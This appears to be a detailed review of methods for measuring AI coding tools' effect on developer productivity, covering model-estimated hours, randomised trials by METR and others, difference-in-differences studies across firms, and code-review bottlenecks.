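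Epoch doesn't know how long anyone worked, so these figures are not efficiency ratios. If a contributor worked eight hours, an estimate of 24 hours of unaided effort would give a ratio of 3. In the latest quarter, 75% of contributor-days had estimates below 12 hours, which would give a ratio below 1.5 for an eight-hour day. But contributors presumably also spent time on reviews, meetings and code that never reached this repository, so their ratio for the merged code alone could be higher.

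Assigning the hours to days by commit date can also produce days with more than 24 hours of work, even without AI. If an engineer spends a week writing a 30-hour change by hand and commits it all on Friday, Friday appears to contain 30 hours of work. Epoch acknowledges that it has no independent record of working days to check this against. The contributors and the project also changed as the repository grew, so better AI may not account for all of the increase.

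The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but their estimates of the hours differed much more. On the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error of that size can greatly change the share of days that reach a fixed threshold. For example, if the middle estimates were all half the true figure, the share of days worth at least 24 hours in the latest quarter would be 25.1% instead of 8.2%. The direction of the trend is less sensitive to such errors, since the share of days above 12 hours also more than tripled from late 2025.

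Epoch repeated the estimates for 20 changes with the models set to reason at length, and the median estimate changed by about 10%. Also giving the models the full code and tools for reading files made a median difference of zero. The estimates are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't establish whether Epoch's estimates are accurate, because METR gave GPT-5 the whole conversation, while Epoch gave its models only the finished change.

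### Why both results are upper bounds

METR calls its ratios a "soft upper bound" on the productivity gain, and Epoch AI says its estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved. One reason is task substitution, in which people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In METR's sample of eight pull requests, the staff member said that three and a half would not have existed without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If the same share applied to someone with a ratio of 5, the work they would have done anyway would have taken only about 2.7 times as long without AI as all their work took with it.

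Without AI, people would also have built some things differently. Epoch asks models to estimate the time needed to reproduce "the exact code change that was merged", while METR asks for the time needed to produce equivalent output. Wordy code can therefore inflate Epoch's estimates, as it does estimates from formulas based on lines of code, although Epoch warns the models that the number of lines is a weak guide to difficulty. METR's estimates were still related to code length. For one staff member, the number of lines changed each day accounted for about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's estimates. Some of this relationship is expected because more work usually means more code, but wordiness may account for part of it.

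A ratio for work done with an agent also excludes the rest of the workday. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a fourfold saving, and four hours in meetings, which the ratio doesn't cover.

hours without AI = 4 × 4 + 4 = 20

ratio for the whole day = 20 / 8 = 2.5

Applying the ratio of 4 to the researcher's whole job would overstate the gain by 60% if AI did not speed up any work in the other four hours. If the researcher spent two of those hours on writing or analysis that AI sped up even more, the ratio for the day could be above 4. This is partly why METR calls its bound soft, though it doubts that this was true of its own staff.

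The bound could also fail if the models missed work. Epoch's analysis excludes investigations and designs that never became merged code. Both teams asked how long an engineer who already knew the code would take, so adding up the estimates for a large project leaves out the time needed to learn the code. This omission hardly matters for a single bug fix, but learning time could be a large part of the unaided effort on a project like the Pernambuco chat assistant, which was built with unfamiliar technology.

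### How accurate the estimates are

Anthropic's study has the best available test of language models' estimates against recorded hours. It used 1,000 tasks from open-source projects that had logged both a developer's estimate and the time each task took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time for each task from only its title and description.

| Who estimated | Correlation with actual time (log scale) | Correlation of rankings |
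|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude, after ten examples with actual times | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for 21% (the squares of the values in the first column). The developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken. Giving Claude ten worked examples hardly improved its estimates and made its rankings slightly worse.

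METR reports a correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 and notes that this is higher than the developers' 0.67. However, the developers' estimates were compared with recorded time, while GPT-5's were compared with estimates by METR's staff. The 0.83 therefore shows that GPT-5 agreed fairly well with the staff, not that it was more accurate than the developers. Correlation also does not measure consistent overestimation or underestimation, so the result would still have been 0.83 if GPT-5 had doubled every estimate.

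In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tested a similar method by having a small model, GPT-5 mini, estimate how long 1,000 problems from the programming competition website Codeforces would take to solve. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and were generally too long. This is a strict test, because the fastest people in a programming contest are much faster than an ordinary experienced developer. It is also a poor guide to commercial work, where problems are rarely fully specified at the start.

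On the evidence so far, a model's estimate of a single task is no more accurate than a developer's memory. Models are more useful when there are many tasks. Nobody could have asked METR's staff to reconsider 5,305 sessions one by one, or found the engineers behind every change to Codex and expected them to remember it. A model's estimates also depend less on who asks the question and how. When Anthropic reworded its question for 1,800 conversations, the two sets of estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. A model does not have a developer's incentive to protect a job or live up to an expected tenfold gain, but an AI company that uses its own model to assess its own product still chooses the question.

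A consistent method is most useful for tracking a trend, because a constant error cancels out, as it does when Shore compares a team with its own estimates. Two findings suggest that a language model's errors are less constant.

In Anthropic's test, Claude overestimated the time needed for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. Suppose a model estimates one hour for a half-hour task and four hours for an eight-hour task. If developers switch from giving their agents half-hour tasks to giving them eight-hour ones, the unaided effort per task grows 16-fold, but the estimates grow only fourfold. The same error would overstate the output of a day spent on many small changes.

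The model's mistakes may also depend on which agent did the work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested models that judged whether coding agents had solved real software issues, and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. The same judging model's error rate changed from one version of an agent to the next. On the same task, judges were more likely to accept a failed solution from a more capable agent. Li's judges did not estimate hours, but METR's method also relies on a model to judge which work succeeded. If failed work becomes more convincing as agents improve, the estimated saving will rise even if the real saving stays the same.

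How analysts summarise the estimates can also affect the trend. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to need eight or more hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures describe what people asked for and don't show whether the agent succeeded. The share would also rise if people simply used Codex more. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Use would have to grow by much more than the threefold increase in this example to explain the whole rise on its own.

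### Calibrating a model against recorded hours

None of these studies compares a model's estimates with the time people took to do similar work by hand on similar projects. A team could collect such data by timing some tasks done without AI. If a typical error is a factor of a little over 2, as in METR's comparison, 34 timed tasks would give the average error to within about 30%, and 100 tasks to within about 17%. The team could then divide future estimates by that average. METR's 34 estimates can't be used for this, because they would only adjust the model to match the judgement of METR's staff.

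It is becoming harder to measure how long developers take without AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who agree may be out of practice and so take longer than they would have a few years ago.

A company with reliable timesheets from before it had AI tools could use them to correct a model's estimates. It would have the model estimate the effort for changes developers made in that period, then compare the total with the recorded hours. If the estimates add up to 1,500 hours and the timesheets show 1,000, the estimates are 50% too high for that company's work. An estimate of 600 hours for a new project would then become 400, and the ratio of unaided to actual hours would fall from 12 to 8. The correction assumes that the model's estimates are off by the same proportion for hand-written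 and AI-written code, which the company could test by having developers rewrite a few of the newer changes by hand.

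## Randomised trials with and without AI

Timed work without AI can serve directly as the baseline, as well as calibrate a model's estimates. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which work developers may do with AI, time all of it, and compare the average times with and without AI.

If developers decide for themselves when to use AI, they will use it on the tasks it suits, and any difference in hours will partly reflect the kind of task. A randomised trial instead assigns AI use at random, regardless of how hard a task is or who is doing it. With enough assignments, the groups with and without AI contain about the same mix of work, even in ways that nobody thought to record. The group without AI then shows how long the other group's tasks would have taken on average without it, but not how long each task would have taken.

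Trials often report the change in time instead of an efficiency ratio. A 20% decrease in time corresponds to a ratio of 1.25, and a 25% increase corresponds to a ratio of 0.8.

### Tasks, developers or projects

When researchers randomise tasks, each developer works both with and without AI, so her skill affects both averages equally. But somebody has to define the tasks in advance, and what she learns from an agent on one task may help her with a later one she does without AI.

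When a trial randomises developers, some get AI for all their work and others work without it. This design suits tools that change how a person organises a whole week, but differences between people make the result less precise. Judging by the spread in Nichols's programming exercises, if 16 developers were split into two groups, lasting differences between them could change the ratio by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

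Randomising whole projects would come closest to testing a claim about a project, because the measured hours would include planning, design and coordination. But each project supplies only one observation, so if effort varies as much as in the earlier example of loosely matched projects, a trial would need about 110 projects in each group to keep chance errors within a factor of 1.2.

### The first trials

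Early trials tested tools that completed lines of code. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. If that means they took 55.8% less time, developers without Copilot took about 2.3 times as long. Becker and colleagues object that the task was very basic, that developers could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

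*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of their developers access to a coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The number of completed tasks can rise without any gain in productivity if developers divide the same work into smaller tasks.

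Pooling trials does not remove such differences. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised, but their designs differed substantially and half took place in laboratories. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity in the literature and found that a study typically uses five of them.

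### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues tried to combine real work with a fixed measure of the result. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. For each task, the developer forecast the time with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on changes requested by reviewers. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip,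 they could not look more productive by writing longer code or dividing the work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The efficiency ratio, which is the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with AI allowed, was therefore 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98.

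The raw average completion times with and without AI differed by 34%. Random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. In a trial of this size, random assignment only approximately balances the groups, and an independent measure of each task's difficulty helps correct the remaining imbalance.

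The recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They also spent somewhat more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its failure to use knowledge that nobody had written down.

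Most of these conditions don't apply to someone starting a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues consider their result compatible with large gains on such projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data, assuming that effects vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. Repeated trials could then give anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase.

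The trial also tested tools that newer ones have long since overtaken. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The limit was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. These measurements don't show how much faster a developer works with the models, but the 19% slowdown is not an estimate of how current coding agents affect developers' speed.

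### Felt and measured speed

The trial's comparison of measured times with people's beliefs is less outdated. The table scales each result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 | 1.6 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 | 1.6 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 | 1.3 |
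| Developers' belief after the study | 80 | 1.25 |
| Measured time | 119 | 0.84 |

Months of experience barely changed the developers' views of what AI contributes. Yet they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. A developer's estimate can therefore be a useful measure of a task's size even when she misjudges what AI contributes, which supports Shore's way of using estimates.

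Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, which could make an hour feel shorter. The evidence does not show whether developers accepted slower work because it was easier.

Developers can overestimate or underestimate how much AI speeds them up. Participants in this trial overestimated it by a factor of 1.5, but *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with Copilot in which participants underestimated their gain. Dividing every self-reported ratio by 1.5 would therefore be a mistake, and even a sincere report of a large speed-up needs to be checked by measurement.

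### The follow-up of late 2025

In August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading, METR began a second trial with the latest tools. This trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those used in the first trial (METR, 2026).

| Trial and group | Change in time | Confidence interval | Efficiency ratio |
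|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The returning developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes their result as "essentially unchanged", apparently because it overlooks the minus sign in the later figure. Both intervals for late 2025 include zero, so on their own these data can't rule out that AI made no difference.

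METR thinks the true gain was larger, mainly because more developers than before refused to take part, unwilling to do half their work without AI. Those most convinced of AI's value were the most likely to refuse. If they were right about how much AI helped them, the trial left out the developers with the largest gains.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. This happened to some extent in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

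METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but lower pay probably contributed, so the number of refusals does not reflect only how much developers valued the tools.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow, the average time recorded without AI will be too low. For example, if a developer has a two-hour task and a ten-hour task to do without AI and gives up on the longer one, the average will be two hours instead of six.

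The last major problem was timekeeping. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

A hypothetical developer has 32 tasks. AI doesn't help with small repairs, doubles her speed on features, and makes her ten times as fast at converting old code to a new format.

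| Kind of task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small repairs | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Features | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Conversions | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Together, the tasks would take 120 hours without AI and 64 with it. The next table shows the results a trial would give, ignoring random variation, if she submitted only some of them.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio |
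|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 120 | 64 | 1.9 |
| All except the conversions | 80 | 60 | 1.3 |
| The repairs and half of the features | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Only the repairs | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |

Withholding two of the 32 tasks lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.3. Because a coin flip still assigns the tasks, each ratio is correct for the tasks she submitted. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

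In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for this pattern in METR's data. Allowing AI cut the time by 6% across all tasks and by 12% on those where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. The estimated reduction was 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. This gave a reduction of about 20%, or a ratio of 1.25. TFD calls this a rough exercise, because no analysis of submitted tasks can show what happened on the others. If many of the missing tasks were like the one that would take two hours instead of 20, the estimate is too low.

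Lost practice has the opposite effect and raises the measured speedup. *cyborg evals* gives a hypothetical task that took eight hours by hand in 2024 and takes 20 hours today, because engineers have come to depend on AI. If the same task takes four hours with AI, the ratio is 5 against today's unaided developer and 2 against the developer of 2024. The ratio of 5 is relevant to a company asking what it would lose by cancelling its AI tools, while the ratio of 2 is relevant to a claim that AI has made software cheaper than it used to be.

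METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration", but that this trial method is "now unreliable".

### New designs

METR has considered running shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same fixed task, which would stop developers from withholding their own. Randomising developers instead of tasks would have a similar benefit, but METR expects it to worsen the selection bias in who takes part and to measure the effect less precisely. Its other options are to study transcripts and similar records, design better questionnaires, and test what agents can do by themselves.

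In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot of the fixed-task design. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

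Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the trial compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the effort needed without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as working without AI, but the pilot can't measure the speedup from Opus 4.6. The 1.8 ratio between the models also depends on how progress slows. If the Opus 4.6 group had made all its improvements by the sixth hour, the fairer comparison would be 6 / 4.4, or 1.4.

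*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people on a fixed set of tasks with each new model and comparing their times with estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. It estimates a cost of about $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI, which implies about $200 an hour. At that rate, measuring the unaided times instead would cost $100,000 for one attempt at each task if each took ten hours by hand, though researchers could reuse the times for later models.

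### From tasks to projects

As with the researcher who spends half the day in meetings, a ratio measured on coding tasks doesn't cover the rest of a project. If AI does not affect the other hours, and the contents of the project are fixed:

project ratio = 1 / (share of hours on the tasks / task ratio + remaining share)

Here the shares are of the hours a project would take without AI. Suppose coding would fill 60% of a 1,000-hour project and AI makes coding three times as fast. The project then takes 600 hours, with 200 for coding and 400 for other work, so the ratio of hours without AI to hours with AI is 1.7. Even if coding took no time, the ratio would only rise to 2.5.

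Some of the other work may also be harder for AI. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what a new product should do may be more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

The result also depends on how task times are averaged. METR's trials analyse the logarithms of task times, so a 2-hour task counts as much as a 20-hour one. For the developer with 32 tasks, that kind of average gives a ratio of about 1.4, while her total hours give 1.9. Someone budgeting a project needs the ratio of total hours.

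Short trials also end before anyone has to build on the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested whether people understood programs they had written with coding agents, then had them extend the programs without the agent. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. The agents' code was a better starting point, but people's weaker understanding made it harder to extend, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of the extensions. On a long project with many extensions, either effect could outweigh the other.

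A project can also gain more from AI than a trial that times one task at a time can measure. Such a trial doesn't capture the meetings a team avoids when one developer does the work of four, as at Itaú, or the benefit of running agents on several features at once.

### Building the same project twice

Researchers could avoid these conversions by having separate teams build the same system and randomly choosing which teams may use AI. Simula's four-company study shows that this is practical, although none of its teams used AI.

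The appointment system from the section on function points can illustrate what a trial costs. At ten hours per function point, building it once without AI takes 1,640 hours. Suppose the true ratio of hours without AI to hours with AI is 5, so a build with AI takes 328 hours, and labour costs $60 an hour. The last column shows the range in which a trial's measured ratio would fall 95% of the time if teams varied about as much as Simula's did.

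| Builds without AI | Builds with AI | Total hours | Labour cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,968 | $118,000 | 1.9 to 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 9,840 | $590,000 | 3.2 to 7.7 |
| 7 | 16 | 16,728 | $1.0 million | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 19,680 | $1.2 million | 3.7 to 6.8 |

Building the system twice would therefore show that AI helped, but could not distinguish a doubling of productivity from a tenfold gain. Because builds with AI are cheaper, a trial can save money by including more of them than builds without AI. Seven builds without AI and 16 with it are about as informative as ten of each and cost 15% less. Tool fees and the client's time would add to all these costs.

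Such a trial would measure the ratio between effort with and without AI for a complete job, from reading the requirements to passing the acceptance tests. A fixed specification would stop teams from adding features just because AI made them easy. The trial would measure the uplift on old tasks if the specification describes what a team would have built before AI, and on new tasks if it copies a system that an AI-assisted team chose to build.

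Enforcing a ban on AI for months would be difficult. In the early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, even though the developers knew they were recording themselves. If the teams assigned to work without AI secretly used it for half of the appointment system, and it made them five times faster on that half too, their hours would fall to 984 and the measured ratio would fall from 5 to 3. Companies willing to give up AI for a whole project may also be unusual, as METR's remaining volunteers were.

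A *crossover* design would get more data from each team by having it build two systems of similar size. Half of the teams would use AI only for the first system, and the other half only for the second. Each team's skill would then affect the results with and without AI equally, and no team would build the same system twice. But every team would have to complete one whole project without AI.

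## Records from many teams and firms

Most software companies keep records of code changes, reviews and finished tasks, and researchers can check whether these records change when developers start using AI. The records cover far more work than any trial, and few companies would let researchers randomly choose which projects may use AI. The records' weaknesses are that they rarely include hours worked and that companies and developers chose when to adopt the tools.

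### Before and after in one company

The simplest design compares a company's records from before and after it adopted AI. The earlier period is the baseline, so the analyst has to assume that nothing would have changed without AI.

In *Intuition to Evidence*, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) used this design at Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy. From September 2024 to August 2025, 300 of its engineers worked with DeputyDev, an in-house AI tool that reviews code and, in its later form, also writes it. The main result is that review time fell by 31.8% between the first and second halves of that year.

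| Average per pull request | September 2024–February 2025 | March–August 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cycle | 150.5 hours | 99.6 hours | 33.8% |
| Review | 128.8 hours | 90.5 hours | 29.8% |

The 31.8% is the average of the two reductions. More importantly, the company was already using AI in the first half of the year. DeputyDev had been reviewing pull requests since September 2024, and only its code-writing feature was new in March. Kumar and colleagues also say that the improvement followed "process optimization interventions", which they don't describe. The 31.8% therefore combines the effects of the new feature, any improvements to the AI reviewer, the process changes and any other changes at the company that year. The paper's statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the drop, but they can't show how much each of these causes contributed.

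An earlier experiment at the same company better isolates the effect of the AI reviewer. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that the tool reviewed a third of pull requests in July and August 2024, while the rest formed two control groups. Excluding the largest quarter of pull requests and the smallest tenth, review took 23% less time with the tool. All three groups were observed over the same month at the same company, so a process change would have affected them equally.

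The before-and-after figure understates AI's effect if the AI reviewer was still saving 23% that winter, because the baseline of 128.8 hours would then have been about 167 hours without it. The figure overstates the effect if the process changes caused most of the later drop. These hours are calendar time, which a pull request mostly spends waiting, so a review that ends 38 hours sooner does not save 38 hours of work.

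Kumar and colleagues also compared the 30 heaviest users of the code-writing feature with the 30 lightest. The heavy users shipped 61% more code than before and the light users 11% less, and the researchers treat the gap of 73 percentage points as the effect of the tool. But the light users started out shipping 50% more code than the heavy users, although the researchers say they matched the groups on past productivity. A developer with a lot of code to write in a given quarter will also use a code generator more. The two groups together shipped only 18% more code than before.

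### Borrowing a baseline from those who have not adopted

A *difference-in-differences* design uses a second group to estimate what would have changed anyway. Suppose two firms count function points, and only one of them adopts a coding agent at the start of 2025.

| Hours per function point (invented example) | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopted AI | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Firm that had not yet adopted | 20 | 16 | −20% |

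A before-and-after comparison gives the first firm a ratio of 10 / 6, or 1.67. But the second firm improved by 20% without AI. If the first would have done the same, it would have needed 8 hours per point in 2025:

estimated hours without AI = 10 × 16 / 20 = 8

efficiency ratio = 8 / 6 = 1.33

The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI, the adopting firm would have changed by as much as the other firm did. The firms can start at different levels, as these do. The analyst also has to choose whether to compare changes as percentages, as here, or in hours. If the adopting firm would instead have improved by the same number of hours as the other firm, it would have dropped from 10 to 6 without AI, and the ratio would be 1.

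Nobody can observe the trend an adopting firm would have followed without AI, so researchers usually check whether adopting firms and the comparison group followed similar trends before adoption. Similar trends make the comparison more credible, but they can't rule out another change that began at the same time as adoption. For example, a new head of engineering might buy AI tools and cancel half the meetings in the same month.

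When many firms adopt at different times, researchers can use a *staggered* version, in which each firm serves as a comparison for earlier adopters until it adopts AI itself. The standard regression can give biased results here because it also uses firms that have already adopted as comparisons. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), which simulates software teams so that the true effect is known, includes this regression as an example of a biased method. Suppose AI raises a firm's output 10% above its pre-AI level in the first year and 30% above it in the second. A firm in its first year gains 10%, while a firm in its second year goes from 110 to 130, a gain of 18%. Compared with the earlier adopter, the newer one seems to have lost about 7% of its output because of AI. Newer methods compare adopters only with firms that have not adopted yet or never do.

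### A company that doubled its pull requests

The choice of study design can greatly change the estimate, even within one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Developers began using AI in different months, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never did, so the researchers could compare each adopter's change with that of colleagues.

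| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, relative to before |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer against her own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.81 times |
| The same, after removing changes shared by colleagues in each month | 1.46 times |
| Average effect since adoption, under two stricter methods | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

The last row averages over all the months since each developer adopted the assistant, so its estimates should be lower if the gain grows with use. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level.

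He and colleagues' main estimate is 1.46 times, but they think AI's full effect could be larger. Their difference-in-differences design removes any change that affected all developers at once, and AI may have caused some of those changes. For example, AI reviewers began checking nearly everyone's pull requests, including those of people who wrote code by hand. They therefore put AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. They also regard the firm as close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. In its older repositories, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

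Comparisons between firms can also be biased by which firms adopt first. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot were already hiring more people each month before it launched. If they were growing faster anyway, comparing them with later adopters would attribute growth to Copilot that it didn't cause. A before-and-after comparison would instead understate Copilot's effect on hiring, because much of the slump in hiring had other causes. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

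Raymond and Dillon used the dates of each firm's regular contract reviews with GitHub, which the firms had fixed before Copilot existed. A firm was more likely to buy Copilot once a review had brought its lawyers, security staff and buyers together. Firms with earlier reviews were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted it a year later, for reasons unrelated to their growth. Among firms that adopted because of the timing of a review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, while total technical headcount did not change. The study didn't measure how many hours a piece of software took, but other studies could use contract dates to estimate Copilot's effect on output.

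### From code to finished software at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the broadest study of output so far. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track their engineers' work. The data covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, tasks, calendar entries and use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The study applies a staggered difference-in-differences design separately to assistants that only suggest code and to agents.

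They follow the work from code to finished software. An *issue* is a task in a tracking system such as Jira. A team marks the issue as resolved once the code is in use. An *epic* is a feature or project made up of many issues.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
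| Issues and epics resolved | Small increase (not significant) | Small increase (not significant) |
| Total employment | No significant change | No significant change |
| Engineering employment | No significant change | No significant change |

For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished output, a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, and a fall of more than 13.8% in engineering employment. Even if output had risen 12% and engineering employment had fallen 13.8%, output per engineer would have risen by a factor of only 1.3 (1.12 / 0.862), and the actual factor is probably lower.

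Teams with agents might be resolving the same number of issues but making each one bigger. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and found that the average predicted time did not change after teams adopted agents.

Once firms had agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review was holding back the extra code.

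The results are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools. If only half of a firm's engineers used agents, a 30% increase in the firm's code would mean about 60% more from each user. The figures therefore can't be applied directly to a team that uses the tools heavily. The averaging doesn't explain why code rose more than finished software, since both were measured across the whole firm.

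The parallel-trends argument is plausible but not conclusive. Chen and Stratton point out that approval and testing take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. These delays affect how long a firm waits for a tool once it wants one, but keen firms also start the process earlier. Adoption is also hard to date. In earlier work for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from its first business licence for Copilot or Cursor, which misses engineers who were already paying for a tool themselves. If engineers at the comparison firms are using AI without being counted, the measured effect will be too small.

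Jellyfish's customers are also firms that pay to monitor their engineers, so they may not be typical. The records end in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for less time than a large feature can take to finish. The records also don't include the hours spent on each feature, so they can't be used to calculate an efficiency ratio for a project.

### The review bottleneck

Before releasing code, a team usually has to review, test and integrate it. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a team whose first quarterly report after adopting AI shows more code and more completed tickets. Six months later, the bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking it. Review queues are longer, incidents are up, and senior engineers are spending their time correcting code that had looked fine.

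A modest increase in code can cause a large delay. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day, and both the arrival of changes and the time each one needs vary at random. A standard formula for queues gives the average time from submission to approval:

days to approval = 1 / (changes she can handle per day − changes arriving per day)

When a reviewer receives eight changes a day, approval takes half a day. If AI raises the number to 9.6, she works 20% longer, but her colleagues wait 2.5 days for approval, five times as long as before.

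Effort depends on the hours people spend reviewing and revising, while waiting affects the schedule. In a hypothetical project that would take 1,000 hours without AI, an agent halves the time spent writing code.

| Work | Without AI | With AI, same review effort | With AI, more review effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 400 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Review and revision | 150 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
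| Everything else | 450 hours | 450 hours | 450 hours |
| Total | 1,000 hours | 800 hours | 900 hours |
| Efficiency ratio | | 1.25 | 1.11 |

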